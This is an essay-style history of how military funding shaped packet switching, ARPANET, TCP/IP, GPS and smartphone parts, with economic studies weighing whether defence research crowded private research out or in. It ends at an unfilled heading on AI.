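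Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, measured networks by their redundancy level, which is roughly the number of links per station. A network with just enough links to join all its stations has a level of one. A grid that connects each station to four neighbours has a level of two, since each link serves two stations. Baran simulated attacks on a network of 324 stations. At a level of about three, almost every station that survived could still reach the others, even after a very heavy attack, and further links added little. The Air Force liked the idea, but the job of building the network would have gone to the Defense Communications Agency, which knew telephone circuits and had little experience of digital equipment, so the Air Force withdrew the proposal.

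Donald Davies reached almost the same design in November 1965 while thinking about civilian computing. He worked at the National Physical Laboratory, a civilian government laboratory in Britain. Engineers had recently developed time-sharing, which let many people use one large computer at once, some of them by telephone. Davies heard at a seminar that such calls could last an hour and carry very little data. As he recalled in History of Computer Communications' *Donald Davies*, designers had tried hard not to waste the computer's time but had ignored the cost of the telephone line. In December he proposed a national data network, and by June 1966 he was using the word "packet". He had not read Baran's work, yet he chose the same packet length, 1,024 bits, and the same line speed.

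Each junction receives a whole packet before passing it on, so Davies had to show that the delays would not make the network too slow. On a line that carries 2,400 bits a second, a 1,024-bit packet takes about 0.43 seconds, so a journey over five lines takes more than two seconds. At 50,000 bits a second, the same journey takes about a tenth of a second. ARPA's planners had intended to use the slower lines. According to *Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1997), they raised the speed to 50,000 after meeting Davies's colleague Roger Scantlebury at a conference in 1967, where they also learned of Baran's work.

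Leonard Kleinrock, who studied the mathematics of networks at MIT, has a rival claim to packet switching. Leiner and colleagues, who include Kleinrock, credit him with the first paper on its theory, in July 1961. Davies argued shortly before his death in 2000 that Kleinrock's early work dealt only with message switching, an older telegraph method that relays each message whole, and Baran reported the argument with apparent sympathy. All these men had a personal interest in the answer. Whoever is right about Kleinrock, Baran and Davies invented packet switching independently, Baran to solve a military problem and Davies a civilian one.

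### What ARPANET was for

In 1966 Bob Taylor, who ran ARPA's computing office, asked the agency's director, Charles Herzfeld, for a million dollars to connect the computers ARPA paid for at universities and research firms. Herzfeld agreed. Taylor remembered the meeting lasting 20 minutes. In an interview for DARPA (2007), Herzfeld doubted it had taken even that long, because the two had discussed the idea many times.

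Taylor wanted researchers to share costly machines and programs. Software for one make of computer would not run on another, so each centre rewrote what others already had. In 1969 ARPA estimated that this duplication more than doubled the national cost of creating and maintaining software, according to *A History of the ARPANET* (1981), which Bolt Beranek and Newman, the firm that built the network, wrote for the agency. The history lists two objectives, learning how to connect computers and making computer research more productive through "resource sharing". Earlier documents also describe this second aim. The programme plan of June 1968, quoted in Living Internet's *Lawrence Roberts Manages The ARPANET Program*, foresaw thousands of users sharing resources. *The ARPA Network* (1971), which Roberts, the project's manager, wrote with Wessler, also starts from the benefits of sharing computers.

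ARPANET's layout is better evidence of whether it was built to survive a nuclear attack than anyone's memory. Crocker (2019), in *When the words Internet was design to survive a nuclear war appeared*, an email discussion among people who built the network, pointed out that ARPANET could work around a few broken lines but not widespread destruction or the surge of urgent traffic that would follow an attack. Each junction connected to only two or three others, a redundancy level between 1 and 1.5 on Baran's scale. He thought 1.5 was more than enough for a network facing only ordinary equipment failures, but that withstanding an attack required a level of about 3. In 2017 Roberts told Crocker that a network built for nuclear war would have needed four connections at each junction.

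Alex McKenzie, who ran the network's control centre, added in the same discussion that ARPANET's lines passed through a small number of telephone company offices, so the loss of a few large cities would have cut most of them. The junction computers sat in toughened cabinets, but McKenzie recalled that these were meant to protect them from careless staff and curious graduate students. In Hawaii, where the computer had no such cabinet, a student crashed it every day by tapping its power supply for his own project.

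Some ARPA officials thought about nuclear war. Ivan Sutherland, Taylor's predecessor, wanted a military network to be able to survive a bombing raid. Stephen Lukasik, who directed the agency in the early 1970s, gave survivability as one of his reasons for funding ARPANET. He told Crocker that he expected the technology to lead to sturdier designs, and that saying so helped him defend the budget. The Pentagon also hoped a common network would reduce retraining, because military staff who moved between bases had to learn a different manufacturer's computer each time. Every ARPA order had to state how the project would help defence. ARPANET therefore easily passes the funding test, and its funders expected military benefits, but its engineers did not design it for a nuclear war.

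ARPA was also the first customer, because few companies wanted to take part. It invited 140 firms to bid for the junction computers in 1968, and 12 responded. IBM declined, and AT&T was openly hostile to packet switching, according to Krzyzanowski. Many of the intended users were also reluctant. History of Computer Communications records that most of ARPA's contractors did not want to give outsiders access to their computers, and Ruttan notes that Roberts could insist because they all depended on the agency's money. Four sites had joined by the end of 1969. Users then changed the network's purpose, and by 1974 about three-quarters of the traffic was email, which Ray Tomlinson, an engineer at the firm that built the network, had first sent between machines in 1971.

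### How military needs shaped TCP/IP

ARPANET was a single network, whereas the internet joins many. Robert Kahn joined ARPA in 1972, around the time it became DARPA, and worked on sending packets by radio. A radio network had to cope with packets lost to jamming or to users driving into tunnels, but ARPANET's software was designed for a network that never lost a packet, and it stopped working if one was lost. In 1974, Kahn and Vinton Cerf, then at Stanford University, published the design of a replacement that became TCP/IP.

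TCP/IP splits the work of sending data between two protocols. The Internet Protocol (IP) gives each computer a numerical address and moves packets towards it, without guaranteeing that they arrive. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the computers at the two ends, which number the data, acknowledge what they receive and resend whatever goes missing. Machines called gateways, now called routers, link the networks and keep no record of the connections passing through them. If a gateway fails, packets can take another route and the connection continues.

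Military needs influenced the internet's design much more than ARPANET's, so the popular story is partly right about the internet, though wrong about ARPANET. Cerf recalled in the 2019 discussion that the internet project focused on command and control, so survivability mattered again. He expected different countries within NATO to run separate networks that had to work together. In one test he put packet radios in Strategic Air Command aircraft, broke ARPANET into fragments and used the radios to reconnect them. In *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988), David Clark, one of the internet's main architects, ranked survivability first among the design goals because the network would operate in a military context. He ranked accountability, which includes tracking who uses how much, last. Clark thought designers of a commercial network would have reversed the two.

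The Pentagon also adopted TCP/IP as a military standard, in 1980 according to Leiner and colleagues and in 1982 according to Krzyzanowski, and required every computer on ARPANET to switch to it on 1 January 1983. Later that year it split the network, moving operational military users to MILNET, which was to have encryption, and leaving researchers on ARPANET. The Defense Communications Agency, which had run ARPANET since 1975, had worried about unauthorised and frivolous use, and the split freed researchers from many of the agency's security concerns.

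### Civilian money and the web

University computer science departments without a defence contract could not join ARPANET. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds academic research, began funding a network for them in 1980. In the mid-1980s it started NSFNET for all academic fields and made TCP/IP compulsory. ARPANET closed in 1990. The NSF spent $200 million on NSFNET from 1986 to 1995 and raised the speed of the national backbone about 800-fold.

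The NSF barred commercial traffic from the NSFNET backbone, a policy that Leiner and colleagues explain was deliberate. The NSF encouraged the regional networks connected to NSFNET to take paying customers but refused to carry those customers' traffic across the country, which gave companies a reason to build their own long-distance networks. Congress lifted the restriction in 1992, and the NSF retired the backbone in April 1995, when it connected 50,766 networks in 93 countries.

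The web, which many people call "the internet", has no military origin by any of the four tests. Tim Berners-Lee proposed it in 1989 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to help physicists find documents stored on incompatible computers. CERN's founding treaty forbids it to work on military requirements. A University of Illinois centre supported by the NSF developed Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular. The NSF made its first grant for Mosaic itself in 1994, after the browser already existed.

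### GPS, the clearest military case

The Global Positioning System (GPS) passes all four tests. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, physicists at a Johns Hopkins University laboratory that worked for the Navy found that they could calculate the satellite's orbit from changes in the frequency of its signal. They then reversed the method to locate a receiver from a known orbit. The Navy used this method in its Transit system to locate submarines that carried nuclear missiles, and opened the system to civilian ships in 1967. Transit was too slow for aircraft. In 1973 the Pentagon merged Navy and Air Force plans for a successor into one programme under the Air Force, which launched the first GPS satellite in 1978. The Pentagon declared GPS ready for initial use in 1993 and fully operational in 1995, so sources give both dates.

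Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and continuously broadcasts the time and its own position. The signal travels about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a receiver can use the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. One distance places the receiver on a sphere around that satellite, and distances from three satellites leave two possible points, only one of them near the Earth's surface. But the receiver's own clock is cheap, and an error of a millionth of a second would put every distance out by 300 metres. The receiver therefore uses a fourth satellite, which lets it solve for its clock error as well as its three coordinates. Receivers don't transmit, so soldiers can use them without sending signals that would reveal their position, and any number of people can use the system at once.

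On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from New York to Seoul, killing all 269 people on board. The Reagan administration then promised that civilian aircraft could use GPS for free once it was ready. The designers had included an unencrypted signal from the start, though NATO treats this promise as the moment when GPS became available to the public. The airliner's navigation equipment was accurate enough for its route, and investigators from the International Civil Aviation Organization concluded in 1993 that the crew had left the autopilot on a constant compass heading without noticing. NATO nevertheless suggests that more accurate navigation tools could have prevented the deaths. Reagan's promise probably mattered most to manufacturers and airlines, who could now plan on having the signal.

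The promise did not include full accuracy. GPS satellites broadcast an encrypted signal for the military and a simpler open one, which the designers expected to be accurate only to about 100 metres. In tests the open signal was several times more accurate than that, so from 1990 the Pentagon had the satellites add small, changing errors to it, under a policy called selective availability. A timing error of a third of a microsecond shifts a measured distance by 100 metres. Military receivers had keys that removed the errors.

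The policy soon caused problems for the government. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, American forces had too few military receivers and bought thousands of commercial ones, so the Pentagon temporarily switched the errors off. The US Coast Guard set up stations at known positions to measure the errors and broadcast corrections to ships. President Clinton ended the degradation in May 2000. Civilian accuracy improved overnight from about 100 metres to about 20, according to Krzyzanowski, while Kozaryn reported a tenfold gain. The military could accept the change because it had learned to degrade GPS in a chosen region without affecting the rest of the world. The newest satellites lack the hardware for selective availability.

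Civilian receivers still have limits on speed and altitude because they could otherwise guide home-made ballistic missiles. American export rules long classed a receiver as military if it could give positions above 60,000 feet (about 18 kilometres) and at 1,000 knots (about 515 metres a second) or faster, so manufacturers programmed ordinary receivers to stop working beyond those limits. Airliners fly well below both, so most users never notice. The rule covered only receivers that could exceed both limits together, but some manufacturers shut theirs off at either one, which makes them fail on hobbyists' slow-moving balloons above 18 kilometres. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting countries, now uses a threshold of 600 metres a second for airborne receivers. The specification of the open signal is public, so a capable state can build a receiver without such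 limits, and the restriction mainly hinders people who rely on parts they can buy.

### The parts of a smartphone

No armed force conceived the smartphone as a product, paid for its development or was its first large buyer, though its parts have more varied histories. Economists debating these origins usually focus on Apple's iPhone, which went on sale in June 2007.

The touchscreen began partly in a defence laboratory. E. A. Johnson of Britain's Royal Radar Establishment described one in 1965, intended for air traffic control. In the 1970s CERN built touchscreens to control a particle accelerator. Apple's technology for tracking several fingers at once owed much to FingerWorks, a company it bought in 2005. Wayne Westerman and John Elias of the University of Delaware had founded FingerWorks to sell keyboards and touchpads. Westerman had a hand injury that made ordinary typing painful.

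Civilian companies and universities did most of the work on the lithium-ion battery. Stanley Whittingham developed an early rechargeable lithium battery at the oil company Exxon in the 1970s, John Goodenough's group at Oxford University found a better material for one electrode in 1980, and Akira Yoshino built a safer version at the Japanese chemical company Asahi Kasei in 1985. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for video cameras in 1991.

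A cellular network divides a region into small areas, each with its own radio mast, so that distant areas can reuse the same frequencies. Engineers at Bell Laboratories proposed this design in 1947 to serve more telephone customers. The first iPhone used GSM, a standard that European telephone administrations began to develop in 1982. Military research had more influence on some later networks, for which Qualcomm adapted spread-spectrum radio, a technique armed forces had used to resist jamming, so that many callers could share the same frequencies.

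A phone detects which way up it is using motion sensors, which are microscopic mechanical parts in silicon. From 1992, DARPA paid for shared factories where researchers could have such devices made, and Krzyzanowski says manufacturers still use the processes developed there. Carmakers, who needed motion sensors to trigger airbags, were among the large early customers.

Siri, Apple's voice assistant, has the most direct military connection of the smartphone's parts. From 2003 to 2008, DARPA funded a research project called CALO (the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes), whose acronym is also the Latin word for a soldier's servant. SRI, the Californian laboratory where Engelbart had developed the mouse, led 25 institutions in building software that would learn to help its user by watching how they worked. Three of the researchers left to develop a commercial product, forming a company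 in 2007 and releasing an app in February 2010. Apple bought the company about ten weeks later and added Siri to the iPhone 4S in 2011.

### Does paying for the parts count as inventing the phone?

The economist Mariana Mazzucato made the iPhone her leading example in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013). She traced a dozen technologies in Apple's products, including the internet, GPS, touchscreens, batteries and Siri, to research that governments had paid for, often through the military. She argued that private investors avoid research when the results are distant and very uncertain, so governments had taken the greatest risks and created new markets as well as repairing existing ones. She credited Apple with combining the technologies and designing products people wanted. But she thought companies had kept too much of the profit from publicly funded work, and she proposed ways for governments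 to claim a share.

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey and the political theorist Alberto Mingardi replied in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020) that funding a component is not the same as inventing a product. In their view, an entrepreneur guesses what customers will value, bets money on the guess and learns from sales whether it was right. Supplying something an entrepreneur later uses is a different activity, and every product depends on countless earlier contributions. They also argue that most of the military projects were not meant to produce consumer goods, so any useful ones that came out of them by accident don't show that officials are good at choosing which to support.

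The histories of the components support the critics' view of how the phone was invented. Other phone makers could also use GPS, the internet and lithium-ion batteries. The first iPhone had neither a GPS receiver nor Siri, the two features with the clearest military origins, and Apple still sold about six million of them. Mazzucato's list also mixes military and civilian funding. CERN and the NSF are civilian public bodies, so their work supports her case for public funding but is not evidence of a military origin.

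Mazzucato has the stronger argument about intention, at least in some cases. Reagan's administration promised GPS to civilian aircraft twelve years before the system was fully operational, and the NSF wrote its rules partly to get private networks built. Phone makers also pay nothing for the GPS signal, and no company could have launched 24 satellites to sell phones.

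## Would these technologies have come without military money?

A military contract in a technology's history does not show that the technology needed the contract. In the 1770s James Watt could not get accurate cylinders for his steam engines until he went to John Wilkinson, an ironmaster who had built a machine for boring cannon. Ruttan cites this as an early example of how weapons-making helped industry. But Watt had already designed his engine and mine owners wanted to buy it, so somebody might soon have built a similar machine for cylinders.

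Judging whether military money mattered means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Economists call the second the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. Without the contract, another funder might have stepped in and the technology might have arrived on time, or it might have arrived later, in a different form, or never. The four tests of military origin do not distinguish between these outcomes. A technology could pass all four even if civilians were about to produce something similar, and another could fail most of them and still have depended on one early military purchase.

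### Ruttan's answer, case by case

Ruttan argues that military and defence-related research and purchasing were a major source of commercial technology in the United States. In his 2005 paper on five industries, he concluded that commercial development would have come substantially later in each without that spending, though the strength of his judgement varies.

| Industry | What Ruttan thought would have happened without military and related money |
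|---|---|
| Aircraft | Airliners would have developed much more slowly between the wars, and the change to jet engines depended mainly on the military. |
| Nuclear power | It would not have developed at all. |
| Computers | Their large contribution to American growth would have waited until at least the start of the twenty-first century. |
| The internet | No other organisation was ready to pay for it on ARPA's scale. |
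| Space industries | Nobody would have had the rockets to put commercial satellites into orbit. |

On nuclear power, Ruttan could not imagine Washington committing the resources of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, without the fear of a German bomb. He cites the science writer Robert Pool, who reasoned that without the bomb the United States would not have built plants to enrich uranium. Without enriched uranium, he argued, the Navy would probably not have had reactors, and without those there would probably have been no nuclear power stations. Chauncey Starr, a veteran of the industry, thought physicists would have treated fission as a mainly academic matter and used small reactors to make isotopes for medicine and industry.

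Pool's argument has a weak step, because some reactors, including those in Canada's nuclear power stations, run on natural uranium, using heavy water. However, the Canadian design goes back to a laboratory that Britain and Canada set up during the war as part of the Allied work on fission, and Britain's first nuclear power station also made plutonium for weapons. No country developed nuclear power independently of the bomb. Military money was surely necessary for nuclear power to arrive when it did. The claim that it would never have arrived without that money is harder to defend, since the oil crisis of the 1970s would have given governments a civilian reason to look at fission again.

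Douglas designed the DC-3 for airlines in the mid-1930s, so wartime orders cannot explain its design, even though 10,123 of the 10,926 built by the end of the Second World War went to the military. Defence had a stronger link to aircraft development through the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a research body that Congress created in a naval spending bill. Its wind tunnels improved both military and civilian aircraft. Ruttan left open whether an equally good propeller airliner would have been available before the war without military demand.

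He had firmer evidence for jets. Early jet engines burned too much fuel and needed frequent replacement, and manufacturers and the military spent more than a decade learning to build and run them before airlines could use them profitably. When Boeing's engineers considered a jet airliner in the late 1940s, early sales seemed unlikely to cover the cost of development. An Air Force contract for a jet tanker to refuel bombers solved that problem, and the work contributed to the Boeing 707.

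For computers, Ruttan relied on the historian Paul Edwards and on Flamm, the economist who listed the early government machines. Both argued that military support brought modern computing forward by at least ten years. American productivity growth recovered in the 1990s, partly because businesses had adopted computers, so a ten-year delay would have moved that gain into the 2000s. The ten-year figure is an informed guess that no data can confirm.

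Some kind of electronic mail would probably have existed by 2005 without ARPA and the earlier military support for computing, although Ruttan wrote that without them he could not yet have emailed his paper to the publisher. Davies planned a national packet network in 1965 without military money, and in the 1980s the French telephone administration's Minitel terminals gave millions of households an online directory, shops and messages. But Minitel was a national service controlled by one operator, while TCP/IP let any network join. Without ARPA, the internet would most likely have been different, perhaps a set of national systems that connected badly.

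A private project could still depend on military spending. Bell Laboratories developed a communications satellite with its own money, which it could afford because it did not also have to develop a rocket. The satellite went into orbit in July 1962 on a Thor-Delta rocket, which engineers had derived from an Air Force missile.

Ruttan chose industries that had both military funding and commercial success. His examples cannot show how often such funding failed, or what the same engineers would have done without it. He acknowledged that, with rare exceptions, nobody had calculated the programmes' costs and benefits.

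He also doubted that military purchasing would again be an important source of new general-purpose technologies. Defence suppliers made up a shrinking share of a shrinking industrial sector, and enthusiasm for dual-use programmes had faded. He saw no obvious replacement, because private investors rarely wait the twenty or thirty years such technologies take to develop, and only agriculture and health had kept lasting public support for commercially useful research. He guessed that the next half-century would bring incremental change. The rise of commercial AI supports his doubt about military purchasing but counts against his guess that change would be incremental.

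### Does defence research push out private research?

Economists have tried to get round the missing comparison by studying many industries or places at once. Some study how private research changes when governments spend more. Public money crowds out private money when a firm uses it for a project the firm would have paid for anyway, so private spending falls and the public money changes little. In an article for the London School of Economics, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen set out the critics' case, including the fear that defence research could even reduce total innovation.

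Crowding out can also happen through wages. Most research spending pays salaries, and a country cannot quickly train more physicists. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised the pay of American scientists and engineers, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Firms with no government contract then had to pay more for the same people. He concluded that conventional estimates of such spending's effectiveness could be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

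The opposite effect, crowding in, occurs when public spending leads firms to spend more of their own money. A contract may pay for a laboratory that the firm can also use for commercial work, or it may produce a result that suggests a product. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, tested which effect is larger. They related private research spending to government-funded research in earlier years, using data on industries in the rich countries of the OECD and on individual French firms.

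Simply comparing industries that got more defence research money with those that got less would mislead, because governments may choose industries that are already growing, or rescue ones in trouble. Moretti and colleagues therefore replaced the actual change in defence research with a predicted one, which economists call an instrumental variable. They divided each country's total defence research among its industries in fixed proportions, so that the prediction for each industry follows national military priorities. If a government rearms because of a foreign threat, electronics firms get more research money whether or not their own prospects have improved.

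They found crowding in. On average, a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led to an additional 5 to 6 per cent of privately funded research in the same industry or firm. The value of this in money depends on how much each side spends to begin with:

extra private spending per extra public dollar ≈ (0.5 to 0.6) × (private spending ÷ public spending)

Suppose firms in an industry spend $100 million on research and the government spends $20 million. Another $2 million from the government would lead the firms to spend $5 million to $6 million more, or $2.50 to $3 for each added public dollar. If the government already spent $100 million, it would have to add $10 million to get the same response, so each added public dollar would bring 50 to 60 cents from the firms.

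Moretti and colleagues also found that private research rose in the same industry in other countries, and that the extra private research raised productivity. These results count against the strongest version of the critics' case, in which defence money replaces what firms would have spent, but they don't show that defence was the best use of the money. *CHIPS Act Could Boost US Productivity* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that the economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens estimated returns of 140 to 210 per cent on federal research outside defence, counting gains to the whole economy. A government that wanted new industries could have funded them directly if voters and legislators had been willing.

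### Wartime laboratories and the race to the Moon

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied the large increase in American government research funding during the Second World War. Before the war, the federal government had funded very little research outside agriculture. During the war, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), an agency under the engineer Vannevar Bush, signed more than 2,200 research contracts worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

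Gross and Sampat collected the contracts from archives and matched the resulting inventions to the full record of US patents. They divided the country into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. For the years 1930 to 1970, they compared clusters where OSRD had paid for a large share of the 1940s patents with clusters where it had paid for a small share or none.

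By 1970 the clusters with the heaviest wartime funding were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than those without any, although the two groups had followed similar trends before the war. Among funded clusters, doubling the OSRD-funded share of patents, for example from 5 to 10 per cent, was associated with 30 per cent more patenting by 1970. In Middlesex, where MIT's radar laboratory stood, electronics patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell afterwards, and by 1960 had climbed to ten times the pre-war level.

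The growth did not come mainly from the firms and inventors who had worked for OSRD, or from patents that built directly on its inventions. Later federal research money helped but wasn't essential. Gross and Sampat think the war started a self-reinforcing process in which firms moved to places that already had other firms and skilled people, and new companies formed there.

The main threat to this conclusion is that OSRD did not choose its contractors at random. It wanted people who could produce results quickly, and those people might have done well anyway. In the working-paper version, revised in 2022, Gross and Sampat reply that immediate military need, more than commercial promise, determined which subjects OSRD funded. For instance, OSRD put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because rockets looked like weapons for a later war. The similar pre-war trends also support their argument,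 though they cannot rule out every hidden difference.

They add that their method measures the gap between clusters, which can differ from the money's effect on the whole country. If an engineer moves from Ohio to Massachusetts, patents fall in one place and rise in the other, so the gap widens although the country has gained nothing. To look for a national change, they compared American with foreign patenting. In the fields with the most OSRD support, American patenting had grown over 50 per cent more than foreign patenting by 1970. This is good evidence that the war turned American invention towards electronics and communications.

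The evidence from the space race is less encouraging. NASA was a civilian agency, but the Moon programme was a response to Soviet rivalry, and NASA's budget passed 0.7 per cent of national income in the mid-1960s. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, studied how this spending affected American manufacturing and found "only modest economic effects" in the space industries, both locally and nationally.

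Because NASA sought out firms already good at what it needed, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology, rather than NASA's own choices, to work out which technologies a space programme required. They searched American patents from before 1958 for those technologies to find which industries in which counties had relevant skills before the space race began. They then compared manufacturing in industries with and without those skills in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

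Space industries in the skilled counties expanded by 35 to 50 per cent relative to the rest of the counties. Other industries in the skilled counties gained nothing measurable, and neither did neighbouring counties. Firms hired more people and produced more, but they did not become more productive. In *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview published by the American Economic Association, Whalley put the fiscal multiplier, the extra output from each dollar the government spends, at about 0.3. Florida State University, where Kantor works, compares this with 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general.

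The multiplier is the least certain of these numbers. Kantor and Whalley put it at 1.6 in a 2023 draft, so it evidently depends heavily on how it is calculated. Their conclusion about technology changed less, because in the draft they also found no local spillovers and judged the effect to be about the same as that of ordinary government spending. They warned that their estimate of spillovers is probably a minimum, since it leaves out NASA's own laboratories, its spending at universities, benefits abroad and everything outside manufacturing.

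### Why the results differ

These studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Moretti and colleagues measured what firms spend on research, Gross and Sampat counted patents, and Kantor and Whalley measured factory output and productivity. Money can increase research and patents for a long time without making the average local factory more efficient.

OSRD and NASA also paid for different kinds of work. OSRD funded research in fields such as microwave radar and nuclear fission, where much of the knowledge did not yet exist, and academic physicists led most of its major programmes. NASA mostly bought equipment. Its contractors employed 376,700 people in 1965, about 90 per cent of everyone working on its programmes, while universities employed 1.7 per cent. Kantor said in the interview that the programme "cobbled together ideas that were already existing"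 and sped up their development. He thinks money for basic science would have spread further.

The answer also depends on where the benefits fall. A comparison between counties detects only differences between them, so it misses any benefit that reaches every county equally. Apollo's orders, for example, helped bring down the price of integrated circuits, and a radio maker in any county could buy the cheaper chips. Kantor and Whalley allowed for trade and migration between places, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, so their result is better evidence against local technology booms than against distant ones.

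These methods cannot show whether a particular invention would have appeared without military money. Each gives an average over many contracts, and an average increase of 5 to 6 per cent could come from a few projects that changed an industry and many that firms would have undertaken anyway. There is no comparison group for the transistor or packet switching. The best evidence is whether someone without military money was doing the same thing at the time. Davies was working on packet switching without it, and Kilby built his integrated circuit without government funds, but no civilians were preparing to launch a constellation of navigation satellites. This test works better for ideas than for expensive development, since Davies had the idea but did not get the money to build a national network.

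### Did military money change what people built?

A sponsor can also affect which version of a technology survives, as the historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984), a study of the machine tools that cut metal parts. Under numerical control, a machine tool follows coded instructions, originally on tape, instead of a machinist's hands. John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, wanted to cut curves by calculating many points along them. The Air Force gave him a contract in 1949, and he brought in an MIT laboratory, which took over the project and demonstrated a tape-controlled milling machine in 1952.

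Few manufacturers wanted numerically controlled machine tools because they were so expensive, so the Air Force paid to install more than a hundred in its contractors' factories. It also supported APT, a programming language for machine tools that at first needed a large computer. Noble compared numerical control with a cheaper method called record-playback, which General Electric and others had tried in the 1940s. A skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. Noble thought managers and officers preferred numerical control because it moved decisions from the workshop to the office, and that military money meant their choice didn't have to pass a commercial test.

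The choice of calculated instructions was partly technical. Fast aircraft needed parts with curves so complicated that a machinist could hardly cut them by hand even once, so the Air Force had no good cut to record. Noble is more convincing about ordinary workshops, which did not need such curves and could not afford the equipment designed to make them.

Commercial users later changed the technology. During the 1970s Japanese manufacturers, using controls from Fanuc, replaced the costly electronics with microprocessors and sold standard machines to small firms. Operators could increasingly enter and correct programs at the machine, which gave back some of the control that Noble thought workers had lost. By 1982 Japan was making more machine tools than the United States. The military version had dominated for about two decades, and American makers who had concentrated on aerospace customers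 were badly placed when that dominance ended.

Thomas Misa's 1985 essay on the transistor makes a milder version of the same argument. Misa credited the Army Signal Corps with creating an industry, because it paid for engineering and factories as well as research. The Corps' engineers also developed a method to replace hand-soldering of components, and makers of radios and televisions had just as much reason to want one. But Misa stressed that military and commercial needs conflicted. The Army wanted high performance in harsh conditions and would pay for it, whereas telephone and consumer companies needed low cost.

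Civilian firms also adapted the transistor for their own products. Hearing-aid makers used transistors from 1952, and a pocket radio with Texas Instruments transistors went on sale in 1954. In Japan, the company that became Sony licensed the transistor and found that existing types worked poorly at radio frequencies. Its engineers changed the impurities added to the germanium, trying phosphorus although Bell Laboratories had not made it work, and produced transistors good enough for the company's radios. Military demand favoured silicon, but consumer firms kept improving germanium transistors while they were cheaper.

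Edwards made the broadest claim in *The Closed World* (1996). He argued that Cold War strategists imagined the world as a single system that commanders could watch and control centrally, and that this picture influenced which computers engineers built. In the late 1940s many engineers expected analogue machines, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages, to handle control tasks. Digital machines were less reliable and cost more. Funding for SAGE, the air-defence network, made them fast and dependable enough to control events as they happened. On this view, the military helped to decide what people thought computers were for.

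The airline booking system SABRE fits Edwards's account up to a point. IBM engineers with SAGE experience worked with American Airlines to link the airline's own reservation and ticket staff to a central computer, and the system was running across the company by the mid-1960s. The central computer and the instant response came from air defence. But the airline, unlike air defence, had to keep accurate records of very many small transactions, and IBM used transistor machines instead of SAGE's vacuum tubes.

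IBM's most influential design of the 1960s, System/360, was a response to a commercial problem. Early in the decade IBM was making six lines of computers with incompatible software, and rivals were taking its customers. According to Ruttan, System/360 replaced the six lines with a family of machines of different sizes that all ran the same instructions. IBM designed it for both commercial and defence customers. A decade later, hobbyists and small companies built computers that did not depend on a central system, which is hard to reconcile with any strong version of Edwards's argument.

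In 1962 the United States had seven prototype commercial nuclear power stations, which used different coolants and different materials to slow neutrons. This experimentation had ended by the mid-1960s, and water-cooled designs based on the Navy's submarine reactor became standard. The electricity companies did little nuclear research of their own because they regarded a reactor as just another way to boil water. The economists Robin Cowan and Brian Arthur called this path dependence, meaning that an early lead settled the outcome before the alternatives had a chance to improve.

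The number of civilian buyers and the cost of experimenting explain much of this contrast. Thousands of firms could experiment with transistors or small computers, and a failed radio cost its maker little, whereas only a few companies could build a power station, and a failed one was extremely expensive. Military requirements were therefore likely to last longest in technologies that were expensive to test and had few buyers. This doesn't mean the Navy chose badly. The real cost of building an American nuclear plant quadrupled in little more than a decade, but Ruttan attributes the industry's troubles to engineering, cost and safety concerns, and nobody knows whether another design would have avoided them.

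### What the military route cost

The people who worked on military projects could have done something else. By the autumn of 1941, before the United States entered the war, OSRD research had involved 78 per cent of the country's leading physicists and 52 per cent of its leading chemists, according to the working paper by Gross and Sampat. Few people would object to that in wartime, but it is harder to justify for Cold War projects such as SAGE, which was obsolete when the Air Force completed it. SAGE's defenders can point to what IBM learned, but a full account would also include what the project's engineers would have made for other customers.

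The benefits also went to a small group. Ten institutions received 60 per cent of OSRD's money, and MIT, Harvard and the California Institute of Technology alone received nearly half. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia objected during the war that large firms and elite universities were getting the contracts, and that many contractors kept the patents on work the public had paid for. He proposed a science foundation that would spread its grants more widely and keep patents in public hands. Bush wanted scientists to choose the best researchers wherever they worked, and the National Science Foundation that Congress created in 1950 was closer to his plan. The wartime clusters later grew, which suggests that Kilgore was right to expect lasting differences between regions, though spreading the money more thinly might have produced fewer inventions.

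Secrecy delayed civilian use. In 1960 the CIA and the Air Force began photographing the Soviet Union from Corona satellites, in a programme so secret that the CIA's director allowed no written records for its first months. Ruttan found that such restrictions severely limited civilian uses of satellite observation until well into the 1990s. Yet the geographers John Cloud and Keith Clarke traced nearly every important technique of computer mapping to collaboration with secret military and intelligence programmes. Civilians therefore received valuable technology late, usually without knowing where it came from. Britain's decision to hide Colossus was worse for industry, because the machine was no longer useful by the time the secret came out.

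Dependence on one customer could also leave a company with a product nobody else wanted. American aircraft makers between the wars had unsteady revenues because military orders rose and fell, and they could afford little research of their own. Seymour Cray, the leading designer of supercomputers, built the fastest machines of their time for weapons laboratories, weather forecasters and other government users. Demand fell when the Cold War ended, and in 1995 his last large venture, Cray Computer, went bankrupt after failing to find a buyer for its newest machine.

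## When did armies start buying from consumer markets, and where does AI fit?

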